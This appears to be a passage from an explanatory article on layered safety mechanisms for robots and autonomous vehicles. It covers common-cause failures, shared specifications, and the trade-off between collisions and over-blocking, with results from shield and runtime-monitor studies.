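A loader catches errors that would affect every trip, while a run-time mechanism catches deviations on a single trip. The two can also support each other. For example, a loader could prevent a vehicle from starting if its emergency braking is off in at least one driving mode, as it was in Uber's car.

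Additional layers help much less if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose a monitor and a backup controller each fail in 1 of 100 dangerous situations, for unrelated reasons. Both then fail in 1 of 10,000. But if they also share a scanner that misses the obstacle in 1 of 1,000 situations, both fail in about 11 of 10,000. A third layer that used the same scanner would reduce this only to about 10.

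*Synergistic Simplex* applies the same reasoning to software. The conventional program may use the network's lane boundaries because obstacle detection does not depend on them. It must not use the output of any learned component that feeds the network's obstacle detector, because one fault in that component could then make both programs miss the same obstacle.

Layers can also miss the same hazard because they share a specification. SafeGate checks the robot's plan before execution and monitors the robot while it works, so it can catch both a bad plan and a deviation from a good one. But both checks take their conditions from the same templates, so a condition missing from a template is missing from both. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) also warn in their survey of safety research on robot arms, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, that making one layer safer does not guarantee the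 safety of the whole robot. For instance, a misunderstood instruction may cause no harm until the arm touches something much later.

On the wet floor, the layers rely on the same incorrect braking figure. A contact bumper would detect an obstacle without the scanner, but it would still depend on the same brakes. A signal from the cleaning crew would be more useful because it provides separate information about the floor and can reach the vehicle before it has to brake.

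### The cost of blocking too much

The simplest way to cover wet floors is to assume that every floor is wet. The vehicle would then have to stay at about 1.4 m/s wherever it can see only 1.2 m ahead. A 30 m stretch would take about 21 seconds instead of 15, even though the floor is usually dry.

Uncertain perception can cost much more. Scarbro and Mangal also tested their shields on a robot that had to avoid obstacles on a 7 × 7 grid. Its perception software could distinguish only three kinds of observation. The following results come from 200 runs per shield, each at the setting with the fewest collisions:

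| What the shield considers | Collided | Got stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest observation | 1–2% | 98–99% | almost none |
| One probability estimate from all observations so far | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| The worst case over a range of estimates | 6% | 80% | 14% |

"Stuck" means that the shield blocked every action. Considering the worst case prevented more than half of the collisions but cut the share of runs that finished safely from 32% to 14%. Whether to consider the worst case depends on the consequences of a stop.

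The more cautious shield is not always worth using. In Scarbro and Mangal's test of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the system could determine the state almost exactly from its observations. All the shields that could be tested performed about equally well, and at their best settings the system succeeded in 97% to 99% of runs.

Monitors can also intervene when nothing is wrong. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tested a monitor that rejects commands if they would make the rest of a trip impossible. In runs without faults, it rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it checked, and 8% at the setting the researchers preferred. These rates are rough because they come from only a few runs.

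Over-blocking can make a system less safe if it leads people to switch a protection off. Uber had disabled its system's emergency braking to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, according to Fortune. Engineers therefore have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to reduce false alarms.

Better information can do this without giving up protection, as the lane boundaries did in the tests of *Synergistic Simplex*. Similarly, a reliable report of which aisles are wet would let the warehouse vehicle drive at full speed in the others.
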